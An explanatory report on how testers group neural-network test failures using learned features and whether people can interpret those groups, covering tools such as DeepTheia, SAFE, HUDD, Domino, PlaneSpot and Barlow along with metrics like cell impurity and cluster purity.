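# Can people understand the learned features that group test inputs, and how is this assessed?

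## Why testers group inputs and what it means to understand a group

Testers check a machine-learning model by running it on inputs with known answers and looking at where it goes wrong. With a neural network, this tends to produce a long list of errors with little explanation, because the network's behaviour comes from training examples rather than code that someone could read. Testers therefore group inputs so that errors with something in common end up together, then try to work out what they share. Many recent tools group inputs using numbers computed by a neural network, and no person chose what those numbers measure, so people may not be able to make sense of the groups.

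Handwritten digits give the simplest example. MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 greyscale images of digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. The main digit classifier in a 2026 study by Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, *Automated Feature Extraction for Testing Deep Learning Systems through Illumination Search*, reads 99.11% of its test images correctly and misreads about 89 in 10,000. The study concentrates on the digit 5. Its test generator, DeepTheia, slightly alters real 5s until the classifier misreads them. Some of the misread 5s may have thin strokes, some may lean, and in some the top bar may be detached from the rest. The tester then has to work out what they have in common, and whether it is one thing or several.

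### Failures, faults, features and groups

Each image is a test input. *TopoMap* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2025) distinguishes a failure, which is one wrong output, such as a 5 read as a 3, from a fault, which is the underlying defect in the model that produces such failures. One fault can produce many failures, so thirty misread 5s may all come from a single fault, and two sets of test inputs with the same number of failures may expose very different numbers of faults. For this reason, *CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) calls it "highly misleading" to compare testing methods by their failure rates.

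In ordinary software, a programmer can usually point to the fault. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) call the notion of a fault in a neural network "elusive". They instead cluster the mispredicted inputs by similarity and count each cluster as one fault, acknowledging that they assume similar inputs in the same cluster fail for similar reasons. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues adopt the same method five years later and cite its inventors' manual inspection of the clusters as support.

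Inputs are similar here if their features are similar, and a feature is a number computed for each input. People choose and name hand-defined features. For digits, one such feature is the count of pixels brighter than 127 on a scale from 0 to 255, which serves as a proxy for how bold the strokes are. Learned features come from a network, and nobody decides what each one should measure. As an image passes through the network, each unit in each layer produces a number called its activation. Aghababaeyan and colleagues take activations from a late layer of VGG-16, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and treat each one as a feature.

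A group is a set of inputs with similar features. It may be a cluster, a cell in a feature map (a grid with features as its axes), or a slice, which is a group found by an algorithm that searches for inputs on which the model does unusually badly.

Sorting errors by the wrong answer the model gave, such as putting all the 5s read as 3s in one pile, is easier but can separate errors that share a cause. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) gives an example from a model that classifies the direction of a driver's gaze from images of the eye. One group of failures contains eyes looking at the middle centre, a direction the model had never learned to detect. The model labels some of them "top centre" and others "top left". Another group, also mislabelled "top centre", contains eyes whose angle is very close to the boundary between two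 classes. Sorting by wrong label would split the first group and mix part of it with the second.

### What a readable group is good for

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) imagine a developer at a company that is about to release an object detection model for a self-driving car. The developer runs a grouping algorithm over dash-cam photographs and gets back several sets of pictures. The company cannot yet act on these sets, as the researchers point out. It can act on a description such as "the model fails to identify stop signs in snowy environments", either by sending cars to snowy regions to collect more data or by delaying the release in places where it snows. A list of 500 missed stop signs, identified only by file name, would not support either decision.

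The sentence also has to be right. If the model does just as well in snow, the company has spent its money on a weakness that doesn't exist. Johnson and colleagues note that retraining to fix such a weakness can make the model worse on other inputs.

Safety assessment also requires a description of each group in words. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that checks whether car seats are occupied. One group of its failures might consist of images of child seats with a bag in them. Once engineers have named that situation, they can estimate how often it occurs, how dangerous it is and what to do about it, as functional safety standards require. Bags in child seats may be very common, but they cause false alarms, not hazards. A model that misreads the driver's gaze, by contrast, may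 keep the car from noticing that the driver has stopped watching the road. The countermeasures differ too. More training images of child seats with objects in them may fix the child-seat problem, and if they don't, the manufacturer can add radar.

Two road-safety cases from 2026 show why it is useful to state the conditions under which a failure happens, though there is no sign that learned features identified those conditions in either case. Waymo recalled 3,791 driverless taxis because the software might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads (*Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Because the company could say when the failure happens, it was able to tighten the weather limits on its fleet while a full remedy was still in development.

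In the other case, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is examining crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, in conditions where the cameras see poorly, such as glare and airborne dust. According to the regulator's report, as quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with the system engaged. The regulator believes this may have led to under-reporting. Here the condition is easy to describe, but it is hard to find all the cases it might apply to. In July 2026 NHTSA was still requesting more information from the company (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

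Groups also save inspection time. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (2022) assumes that an expert looks at five images per group to decide what they have in common. Across its six test systems, the expert would inspect a median of about 5% of the failing images, though the figure was 26% for one system. This only works if five images are enough to identify what the group has in common. Attaoui and colleagues cite an earlier user study of their own in which five images were enough.

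Some uses of groups do not require anyone to understand them. A program can pick new training images that resemble a failing group and retrain the model on them without anyone knowing what the group is. This is enough for a developer who only wants a better score on similar inputs. Understanding becomes necessary when someone outside the training loop, such as the field team, the regional manager or the safety assessor, has to act.

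### Five things that "understood" can mean

Papers on this subject often report that people can "interpret" or "understand" a group. Those words cover at least five different claims, and evidence for one is frequently weak evidence for the next.

The weakest claim, cohesion, is that people see a group's members as alike. For example, a tester might agree that four 5s from one cell of a map resemble one another more than four 5s from scattered cells do. Zohdinasab and colleagues asked crowdworkers to make this comparison on DeepTheia's maps, and 78.25% of the answers favoured the single cell. They conclude that a high share of failures in a cell is "to some extent human-interpretable". This goes beyond what they tested, since a person can see that four faces look related without knowing what they have in common.

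A stricter test is whether people can recognize new members of a group. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, call this learnability. A person sees some examples of a group, then two new images in random order, one from the group and one from outside it, and chooses which belongs. The score is the average share of correct choices, so guessing gives 50%. The test deliberately requires no words, because a group may rest on a texture or an artistic effect that people pick up at once but struggle to name. The score also depends on the outside image, since a thin 5 is easy to tell from a random digit but harder to tell from a slightly thicker 5. The study includes a harder version of the test in which the outside image comes from the most similar group.

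Describability is tested the same way, except that the person gets a short description instead of examples. If "5s with very thin strokes" is enough for them to pick the right image, the description has conveyed what the group has in common. A low score could mean either that the group's members have nothing in common or that somebody described them badly. A high learnability score for the same group would suggest that the description is the problem.

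None of this yet concerns the model's errors. A failure hypothesis is a statement in words that the model does worse on a described kind of input, and it can be true or false. Johnson and colleagues check it with the performance gap:

gap = accuracy on all relevant inputs − accuracy on the inputs that fit the description

For the stop-sign detector, the relevant inputs are all photographs that contain a stop sign. Suppose the detector finds 90% of all stop signs and 60% of those in snow. The gap is 0.30, so the study's main analysis would count the hypothesis as correct, since it requires a gap above 0.20. If the detector instead finds 88% of the stop signs in snow, the gap is 0.02 and the hypothesis counts as wrong, even if every picture in the slice shows snow.

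That last situation arises easily. A slice-finding algorithm tends to select inputs on which the model failed, so it may return twenty snowy images that the model got wrong and leave out several hundred that it got right. A person who sees the slice may then correctly describe it as "snow" but wrongly conclude that the model tends to fail on snowy images. Johnson and colleagues found no significant link between how many images in a slice fitted a person's description and whether the resulting hypothesis was correct.

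Knowing the cause of a failure is a further step. If the detector does miss stop signs in snow, the training set may have had few snowy scenes, or snow may be covering part of the sign. More snowy photographs should help in the first case but may do little in the second. De Vita and colleagues point out that a fault in the training procedure as a whole, such as a change in how the network's weights are set at the start, can also produce failures concentrated in one region, because the inputs there were already harder to learn. By the same reasoning, a badly chosen learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts a network) might leave a classifier whose errors are mostly on thin 5s. The hypothesis that it fails on thin strokes would then be correct but would not identify the cause.

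The field's terminology blurs this last step. Attaoui and colleagues use "root cause" for characteristics of the images that lead to failure, such as a bag in a child seat. This report calls that a failure hypothesis. It is often enough for a safety assessor, but a developer needs more to choose a repair.

### Reading an axis and reading a cell

To understand a feature map, a tester has to understand its axes and its cells. When the features are defined by hand, the meanings of the axes are already known. Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems*, show a small map of digits with boldness on one axis and discontinuity, the extent to which the strokes are broken up, on the other. The whole bottom row, which contains the digits with thin strokes, fails. Without looking at any digits, a tester can use the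 axis labels to hypothesize that the system fails on thin strokes.

DeepTheia's axes are weighted sums of many activations, so a position of 14 on one of them means nothing to a reader. Its inventors accept that single features may be hard to interpret in isolation, but they hope people will still see inputs in the same cell as a coherent group. The earlier paper requires features to be "discriminative, interpretable, and quantifiable", while the later one requires only that they be discriminative and quantifiable.

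People learn less from a map when they can interpret its cells but not its axes. DeepTheia's maps have 25 steps on each of two axes, giving 625 cells. For the digit 5, using features from VGG-16, DeepTheia filled about 346 of them. Someone who knows what the two axes mean can place every cell, including the empty ones, and can say what changes from one cell to its neighbour. Without that knowledge, they must interpret the cells one at a time from the pictures, and they learn nothing about the empty ones.

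A cell can be hard to interpret even when the axes are easy to understand. The boldness measure counts light pixels, so a large 5 with thin strokes and a small 5 with thick strokes can get the same value and be grouped together.

### What automatic extraction saves

Testers still use learned features, mostly because defining features by hand is slow and sometimes impossible. To define the digit features, three assessors rated 600 images by hand after a pilot round, and the researchers then had to devise a measurement for each property and check it against the ratings. Zohdinasab and colleagues also tested DeepTheia on pictures of pizzas and teddy bears from ImageNet, a very large photograph collection for which they report that no measurable features defined by people were available. A network can produce features for these photographs as easily as for digits, in minutes and without an expert.

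But the network was trained to tell objects apart, and the next step groups inputs whose numbers are similar. Neither step depends on what a person can see, sort or say, or on why the model under test fails. People may therefore understand the resulting group in all five senses of the word, or in none.

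## How network activations become groups of inputs

DeepTheia computes each image's position on the feature map and how close the classifier comes to misclassifying it. To find the position, DeepTheia records a network's activations, reduces them to two numbers, and rounds each number down to get a cell. Each step can produce groups that people cannot understand, for a different reason.

### From an image to a list of activations

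DeepTheia can pass an image, such as a handwritten 5, through the digit classifier under test and record the activations of the last layer before the class scores. Or it can pass the image through VGG-16, the general-purpose object recogniser, and record the output of its last pooling layer, which condenses the patterns that earlier layers detected. Either way, the result is a long list of numbers. Zohdinasab and colleagues use late layers because these respond to higher-level patterns than early ones do.

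Testers who take features from the classifier they are testing don't need a second network, but a bad classifier gives bad features. To study this, the researchers trained a weak digit classifier with a learning rate a thousand times too small. It classified 88.12% of the test digits correctly. They say the weak network scatters 5s that belong together across different cells, so its map fills up without becoming more informative.

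The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. On the unaltered test images, the weak network's features filled 278 cells and the strong classifier's filled 225. But VGG-16's filled 272, and the researchers regard VGG-16 as a good extractor, so a high count alone does not show scatter. The weak network's cells also mixed failures with correct answers far more often, but in that comparison the weak network was evidently also the model under test. A model that misreads 12% of digits instead of 1% will fail in more cells whichever extractor is used.

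### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Even an excellent extractor can respond to things that people do not notice. Training rewards a classifier for accuracy, so it will use any pattern that helps. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave this idea a precise form. They consider a problem with two classes, write the correct label y as +1 or −1, and define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image x, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

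average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it stays useful after an adversary has made the most damaging small change δ to every image:

average of the lowest value of y · f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. For example, a tiny change to the pixels may erase a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, but it won't affect whether the animal has a tail.

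Their experiment shows that networks do learn such features. For each training image, they chose a new class at random, altered the pixels very slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned the image to that class, and relabelled the image to match. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat" while still looking like a dog to people. A new classifier trained only on these apparently mislabelled pictures performed well on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The visible content of the training pictures had almost no relation to their new labels, so the classifier must have learned from patterns that people could not see.

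Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the experiment on five collections of medical images. On one collection of tissue images, the classifier trained on apparently mislabelled pictures reached 59.24% accuracy, averaged over the classes, where guessing gives 11%. On a pneumonia task it reached 81.62%, where guessing gives 50%.

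If such features dominate a grouping, the inputs in each group share something that helps predict their class, but a person looking at them finds nothing in common.

People may be able to see some non-robust features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of these features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with patterns people recognise. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which label a machine would give each one. They did much better than chance on most of the images.

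These experiments also don't show how much such features affect a map like DeepTheia's. The effect may be small. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) characterises non-robust features as low-amplitude directions in the data, and DeepTheia's next step keeps only the directions in which the activations vary most. But a network can amplify a faint pattern before its late layers, so a pattern that is weak in the pixels may still be strong in the activations.

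### Reducing the list to two numbers

A map with one axis per activation would be almost entirely empty, so DeepTheia reduces the number of axes with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation. For the digit maps, the researchers fitted PCA to the training images of 5s, so the two axes show the main ways the network's responses to different 5s vary.

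An image's position l along an axis is a weighted sum of its activations a, each measured from its average:

l = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

Suppose there were only two activations, weighted 0.6 and 0.8 on one axis. An image with activations 1.55 and 1.80 gets 0.93 + 1.44 = 2.37. An image with activations 3.15 and 0.60 gets 1.89 + 0.48, which is also 2.37, although the network responded to the two images differently. The other axis would separate them here, but two axes cannot preserve every difference when there are hundreds or thousands of activations, and images that differ in the discarded directions end up side by side.

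The mixing also makes the axes hard to name. Even if one activation responded only to slant and another only to thickness, an axis that added them would not measure either property on its own.

Zohdinasab and colleagues nevertheless expect people to recognise the cells. A cell can be readable even when the axes are not. For example, suppose every digit 5 is scored for thickness and slant, and the first axis is thickness plus slant while the second is thickness minus slant. Neither axis has an everyday name, but a 5 at position 9 on the first and 1 on the second must have thickness 5 and slant 4, so all the 5s in that cell look alike.

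The example stops working once more properties vary than there are axes. If size also counts towards the first axis, that axis becomes thickness plus slant plus size. A 5 with thickness 5, slant 4 and size 0 still sits at 9 and 1, but so does one with thickness 3, slant 2 and size 4. The cell now holds small, thick, leaning 5s together with larger, thinner, more upright ones. Real digits vary in many more than three ways, so whether a cell is recognisable depends on how much of the visible variation the two axes capture. The only way to find out is to show cells to people, as the researchers did with crowdworkers.

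PCA also doesn't take into account which inputs the network misclassified. It ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, so it will drop a direction that cleanly separates misread 5s from correctly read ones if the 5s differ little along it.

### Rounding down to a cell

To turn a position into a cell number x, DeepTheia multiplies it by a scaling factor α and rounds down:

x = ⌊α · l⌋

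With l = 2.37 and α = 4, the product is 9.48, so the image goes into column 9. If its position on the other axis is 1.10 and α is the same, the product is 4.4, which puts the image in row 4 and therefore in cell (9, 4).

Column 9 holds every position from 2.25 up to, but not including, 2.50. Images at 2.26 and 2.49 therefore share a column. Images at 2.24 and 2.26 are more than ten times closer together but fall in different columns, even if nothing visible changes at 2.25.

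The borders also depend on which other images are on the map. DeepTheia fits the 25 cells on each axis between the smallest and largest values observed during the runs, so cells 0.25 wide cover a range of 6.25. If one unusual image of a 5 stretched the range to 10, the cells would have to be 0.4 wide, which means α = 2.5. The image at 2.37 would move from column 9 to column 5, and the images at 2.24 and 2.26 would now fall in the same column. A tester who had described column 9 in words would have to describe it again.

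The researchers took the figure of 25 from work on an earlier tool, as a compromise between too few images per cell and too many. They also looked through the finished maps to check that nearby cells contained similar inputs. Where they do, the exact borders matter less, because a tester can read neighbouring cells as one group.

### Filling the map with failures

A good classifier misreads so few test images that most cells would contain no failures. DeepTheia therefore makes new images, using a search method called MAP-Elites. For the digit 5, it starts by placing 800 test images on the map. For the next hour, it repeatedly picks an image from a cell, makes a slightly altered copy, and computes which cell the copy belongs to. If that cell is empty, DeepTheia places the copy there. If the cell is occupied, it keeps whichever image is closer to failure.

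The search measures how close an image is to failure by taking the classifier's score for the correct class and subtracting its highest score for any wrong class. If an image of a 5 scores 0.70 for "5" and 0.20 for "3", the next choice, the difference is 0.50. If an altered copy scores 0.41 for "5" and 0.46 for "3", the difference is −0.05, and the classifier has misclassified it. The search compares each image only with others in its own cell, so it cannot spend the whole hour producing versions of the easiest failure.

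DeepTheia alters a digit by tracing its outline as a series of curves, moving some of the points that define them, and redrawing the image. For photographs of pizzas and teddy bears, it uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce a variation of the original guided by a text prompt naming the object. DeepTheia assumes that the altered image still shows the same digit or object. If a redrawn 5 has become a 3, the map will include an error that the classifier did not make.

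The researchers then shade each cell by its failure rate, the share of its images across several test suites that the classifier misread. They outline a cell in bold if the rate exceeds 0.8 and the lower end of its confidence interval exceeds 0.65. A search for failures generated these images, so a rate of 0.9 shows that small alterations easily break the classifier in that cell. The classifier may misread ordinary handwriting in the same cell much less often.

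### Clustering the failures alone

*Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) presents SAFE, a tool for engineers who cannot see inside the network they are testing. SAFE starts with only the images on which the network fails. It uses VGG-16 to extract 512 features from each image, reduces them to 256 with PCA, and clusters the result with DBSCAN, which separates groups at gaps in the data rather than at the borders of a grid.

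DBSCAN needs a radius, ε, and a minimum number of images, MinPts. An image with at least MinPts images within ε is a core point, and core points within ε of each other belong to the same cluster. An image with too few neighbours to be a core point, but within ε of one, is a border point and joins that core point's cluster. DBSCAN treats all other images as noise and leaves them out of the clusters.

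For a model that classifies the position of a driver's head, SAFE set ε to 0.9 and MinPts to 9 and found 20 clusters. Two of the clusters each have a different one of the driver's eyes out of view. In two more, the head is turned to an angle near the border between two of the model's nine classes.

Clusters grow from neighbour to neighbour, so they can take any shape. This suits failures that occur across a range, such as heads turning gradually to one side. But only neighbours have to be similar, so images at opposite ends of a long cluster may look different, and a person who samples five images may not see what connects them. Attaoui and colleagues show ten failures in which the eye is in an unusual position. These form a cluster if MinPts is 10 or lower, but at higher values the algorithm would discard them as noise. SAFE chooses both settings automatically, without human judgement of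 similarity, using the distances between images and a score for how compact and well separated the clusters are.

HUDD, the tool introduced in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, also clusters only the failures, but it compares what drove the model's answers. It starts with the score for a chosen class and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer. At each layer, HUDD divides a neuron's share of the score, called its relevance, among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron with a relevance of 0.9 received contributions of 2 and 1 from two neurons below, their shares are 0.6 and 0.3. The relevance scores for one layer make up a heatmap.

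HUDD measures the distance between every pair of heatmaps. Each image starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variation within clusters. It does this separately for each layer and selects the layer with the most compact clusters.

This should bring the groups closer to the reasons for failure, since two photographs with different backgrounds can have similar heatmaps if the model relied on the same part of the eye. But Attaoui and colleagues, several of whom also worked on HUDD, point out that the distance between heatmaps adds up differences over all neurons, when only a few may be relevant to an error. Many small differences can therefore outweigh a large difference in a relevant neuron. For example, one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, gives a heatmap with 169 × 256 = 43,264 entries, each scaled to lie between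 0 and 1. If every entry differs by 0.01, the distance is 0.01 × √43,264 = 2.08, whereas it is only 1 if the single neuron responsible for the error goes from 0 to 1 and nothing else changes.

HUDD also has to put every failure into a cluster, and its inventors acknowledge that some clusters are "spurious", meaning they contain diverse images with no clear common cause. Even a coherent cluster can be hard to interpret without extra information. The researchers printed the gaze angle on each picture of an eye, which makes it easier to recognise the clusters near a class boundary. Without those numbers, someone would have to estimate the angle from the picture and know where the boundaries were.

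### Adding the errors to the clustering

SAFE and HUDD leave out the inputs that the model got right. The slice-finding algorithms Domino and PlaneSpot include them, and group inputs partly by how the model performed on them. Johnson and colleagues describe both algorithms as error-aware clustering on an embedding (a list of learned features).

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, take their embeddings for photographs from CLIP, a network trained on pictures with text so that an image and a matching phrase get similar numbers. (This later lets Domino attach phrases to its slices.) The clustering model assumes that each slice has a typical region of the embedding, a typical mix of correct labels and a typical mix of predictions. It scores how well an image fits a slice by multiplying:

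share of images in the slice × fit of the embedding × (fit of the label × fit of the prediction)^γ

The setting γ controls how much the errors count. Suppose slices A and B are equally large, and an image's embedding fits A four times better. Its label and prediction together fit B eight times better, because the image is a false alarm, like most images in B. With γ = 0, only the embedding counts, so the odds are 4 to 1 that the image belongs to A. With γ = 1, they are 2 to 1 that it belongs to B. Eyuboglu and colleagues describe γ as a trade-off between coherence and underperformance. A high value produces slices full of the same kind of error, but the images in a slice may not look alike.

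The choice of embedding also affects the quality of the groups. Eyuboglu and colleagues planted known slices in photograph collections, trained classifiers on them, and found that CLIP's features recovered the slices better than the classifier's own activations. With CLIP, the share of a slice's top ten images that truly belonged to it was nearly 15 percentage points higher. The gap was much smaller when the classifier had learned to rely on something that merely accompanied the object, presumably because its activations then encoded that cue. So a general-purpose extractor may form more sensible groups overall, while the tested model's activations hold more information about its shortcuts.

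*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot, which groups images using the tested model's own activations. It reduces each image's activations to two numbers with scvis, a method that combines an autoencoder with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional data so that close neighbours stay close. PlaneSpot then adds a third coordinate, the model's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight. If the weight is 1, two near-identical pictures with confidences of 0.95 and 0.10 are 0.85 apart on that coordinate. That is most of the width of the map, so they will probably land in different groups. This is one way a group of failures can end up without the similar images that the model classified correctly, as in the snow example. PlaneSpot then fits a set of bell-shaped clusters and ranks them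 by error rate multiplied by number of errors.

PlaneSpot's flat map is easy to look at, but its axes mean even less than DeepTheia's. PCA applies the same weights everywhere, so a step to the right always changes the same mixture of activations. A non-linear projection such as scvis can bend and stretch, so a step to the right might go with thicker strokes in one corner of the map and a stronger slant in another. The map's orientation is also arbitrary, because scvis is designed to keep neighbours together and they would stay together if the whole map were turned on its side. PCA gives the same axes each time it runs on the same data. A tester can say that two images are close on PlaneSpot's map, but cannot usefully say that one has a high value on the horizontal axis.

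Plumb and colleagues tested PlaneSpot, Domino and two other tools on models with planted blindspots, their word for coherent sets of images on which a model does much worse. Much of the tools' failure came from merging several blindspots into one group. A person who looked at such a group would see a mixture and might conclude that it had no meaning, even though it combined several meaningful sets. The researchers also inspected PlaneSpot-style maps of large photograph collections by eye. Several known blindspots formed separate patches, but many of the patches were small or oddly shaped, so a standard clustering algorithm would probably miss them even though the projection had separated them.

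### Rules over features from a robust network

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) introduces Barlow, a tool designed to avoid unreadable features from the start. Barlow takes its features from a network with adversarial training. At each step, the training procedure finds the small change to an image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the changed image. Features that such changes can flip become much less useful to the network, so it relies more on features that people can see. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) independently supports this choice. Its experiments generated images that keep a network unit's response the same, and people recognised the images from a robust network significantly more often than those from a standard one.

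Barlow uses the original features rather than mixing them into new axes. For each class, it picks the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the model fails, then builds a decision tree at most three splits deep. Each split compares one feature with a threshold, and each path through the tree defines a group.

For photographs labelled "purse", the tree's best single split was whether feature 1456 was below 0.3641. The tested model misclassified 30.85% of all purses and 41.79% of those below the threshold, and this group contained 64.09% of the errors. These figures imply that the group holds about 47% of the purses and that the error rate among the rest is about 21%. Singla and colleagues then examined the images with the highest feature values, heatmaps, and images altered to increase the feature, and concluded that it responds to buckles. If they are right, the model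 misclassifies purses more often when they lack a buckle.

This is much closer than "cell (9, 4)" to something a developer could use. But the name "buckle" came from people interpreting pictures, and not every feature can be interpreted this way. When Singla and colleagues showed crowdworkers visualisations of one feature for hermit crabs, their descriptions included "hard shell" and "video game". The buckle group is also awkward because its members are alike in lacking a buckle, so someone who saw only the misclassified purses might never think of buckles.

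Filtering out features that people cannot see can also remove features that the model uses. In Mouton and colleagues' tissue images, a robust classifier reached 76.08% accuracy and an ordinary one 88.55%, so the features that adversarial training discourages carry information that ordinary models use. Singla and colleagues accept that when the tested model is not robust, Barlow's features describe the data and may play no part in the model's processing. Ilyas and colleagues argue more generally that any method that forces explanations into human terms can hide features on which the model depends. If an ordinary classifier misclassifies purses because of a faint texture, Barlow can at best report some visible property that tends to occur with that texture.

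## What can be measured without human readers

Showing groups to people takes time and money, so researchers also score groups automatically. Some scores depend only on which inputs the model got right. Others rely on causes of failure that the researchers planted, and others compare the model before and after retraining.

### Separating failures from correct answers

Zohdinasab and colleagues score DeepTheia's maps by average cell impurity, which measures how far the cells mix failures with correct answers. For each filled cell, they calculate:

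impurity = 1 − (share of failures² + share of correct answers²)

If someone draws an input at random from the cell, puts it back and draws again, this is the chance of getting one failure and one correct answer. The researchers then average over all filled cells. Suppose a map has three of them, with ten inputs each:

| Cell | Failures | Calculation | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 1 − (1² + 0²) | 0 |
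| B | 2 of 10 | 1 − (0.2² + 0.8²) | 0.32 |
| C | 5 of 10 | 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) | 0.5 |

The average is 0.27. A cell where the model gets all ten inputs right also scores 0, so a low average means most cells contain either almost all failures or almost all correct answers.

This isn't always what a tester wants to know. If the model fails on 1% of inputs overall, a cell where it fails on half of them is an important discovery, but such a cell, like cell C, gets the worst possible score. The score also depends on how often the model fails. At a 1% failure rate, a single cell containing every input would score 1 − (0.01² + 0.99²), or about 0.02. On the unaltered test digits, the strong classifier's features scored 0.004 and the hand-defined features 0.005 to 0.007, but with so few failures even a useless grouping would score well.

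The generated digits are more informative because far more of them fail. DeepHyperion-CS, the team's earlier tool, alters digits in the same way as DeepTheia but places them on the map by hand-defined features, so a comparison of the two tools is a comparison of features. These are the averages over ten runs:

| Features used for the two axes | Filled cells | Average cell impurity |
|---|---|---|
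| Strong classifier's activations | 262.5 | 0.028 |
| VGG-16's activations | 346.3 | 0.052 |
| Weak classifier's activations | 357.1 | 0.169 |
| Slant and boldness | 288.6 | 0.031 |
| Discontinuity and boldness | 269.2 | 0.070 |
| Slant and discontinuity | 279.2 | 0.083 |

The strong classifier's activations gave the lowest impurity, but only 0.003 lower than slant and boldness, which is less than the variation between runs. Zohdinasab and colleagues still call this advantage statistically significant, and they call VGG-16 comparable with slant and boldness although its impurity is 0.021 higher. The table supports a weaker conclusion, that the strong classifier's features do about as well as the best hand-defined pair and clearly better than the other two. VGG-16's impurity falls between that of the best pair and those of the other two, and it fills more cells than any hand-defined pair.

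The strong classifier also has an advantage unrelated to visible features. DeepTheia takes its activations from the last layer before the class scores, so images with similar activations get similar scores and tend to be either all classified correctly or all misclassified. Its low impurity may mostly reflect how close the classifier is to misclassifying each image, rather than a visible property such as thickness.

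The weak classifier filled the most cells but had by far the worst impurity, so the researchers rightly conclude that the number of filled cells is not enough to judge a map. But this row apparently counts the weak classifier's own failures, so the impurity need not come from poor features. A single cell containing every digit would have an impurity of 0.21 at the classifier's error rate of about 12%. The classifier's map of unaltered digits had an impurity of 0.196, so its error rate alone could account for most of the impurity.

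On photographs, VGG-16 did better than the activations of the tested model, a ResNet50, with an impurity of 0.011 versus 0.021 for pizzas and 0.047 versus 0.061 for teddy bears. The paper summarizes its results as impurity below 0.04 with more than 200 filled cells. However, both teddy bear maps and VGG-16's digit map miss the impurity threshold, and the photograph maps filled only 146 to 185 cells on average.

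About 40% of the cells held a single input, and such a cell always has an impurity of 0. Zohdinasab and colleagues checked that the proportion was similar for ResNet50 and VGG-16, so the comparison between the two is fair. But the overall scores still understate the impurity of cells with several inputs. If 40% of the cells in the ResNet50 teddy bear map score 0, the others must average about 0.10 to produce the overall 0.061. A finer grid would create more single-input cells and lower the score further, until it reached 0 when every input had its own cell and no inputs were grouped.

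### Keeping planted causes apart

A cell can contain only failures and still mix several causes. Checking whether a method separates causes requires knowing them, so Attaoui and colleagues planted causes of failure in images for six driving-related models. They drew masks, sunglasses or a hand over drivers' faces, put objects such as a washing machine on the back seat, and made other images blurred, noisy, dark or smaller. They altered only images the model had got right, so they could attribute the new failures to the alteration. They then mixed these failures with ordinary ones and ran 99 clustering pipelines on them. A pipeline combines a source of features, optional extra training for the feature extractor, an optional step to reduce the number of features, and a clustering algorithm.

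The study measures purity and coverage. A cluster's purity is the largest share of its images that have the same planted cause. A cluster covers a cause if at least 90% of its images have that cause, and coverage is the percentage of planted causes that at least one cluster covers. If 19 of a cluster's 20 images show a mask and the other is blurred, its purity is 95% and it covers the mask. If 16 show a mask and four are blurred, its purity is 80% and it covers neither cause. Purity is not the opposite of DeepTheia's impurity, since every image here is a failure and only the causes differ.

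The researchers' recommended pipeline extracts features with VGG-16, reduces them with UMAP and clusters them with DBSCAN. UMAP is a non-linear method designed, like scvis, to keep close neighbours together. The pipeline's clusters were 94.3% pure on average and covered 28 of the 29 combinations of model and planted cause. When Inception-V3, another general-purpose network, replaced VGG-16, the clusters covered all 29 combinations, but their average purity fell to 90.7%.

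Among pipelines that used a general-purpose network without extra training, median coverage was about 85% with UMAP as the reduction method and 55% with PCA or no reduction. Extra training on images from the driving tasks made the clusters much less pure. Attaoui and colleagues suggest that the networks lost general features that would have helped to recognise the planted causes, since the extra training images contained none of those causes.

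Heatmaps like HUDD's also did worse in this experiment, perhaps because blur and darkness affect every pixel. If one blurred face has a shadow on the mouth and another has a shadow on the eyes, their heatmaps can differ, and the algorithm may put them in different clusters.

Rare causes were harder to find. When a cause accounted for less than 18% of the failures, the recommended pipeline's clusters were still 94% pure, but they covered only 85% of such causes, compared with 100% of more common ones. The three K-means pipelines in this comparison covered only 34% to 51% of the rarer causes. K-means tends to make clusters of similar size, so it spreads a few unusual images among larger clusters. No pipeline did well on causes behind less than 5% of the failures, which is a serious gap in safety work, where a rare failure may be the dangerous one.

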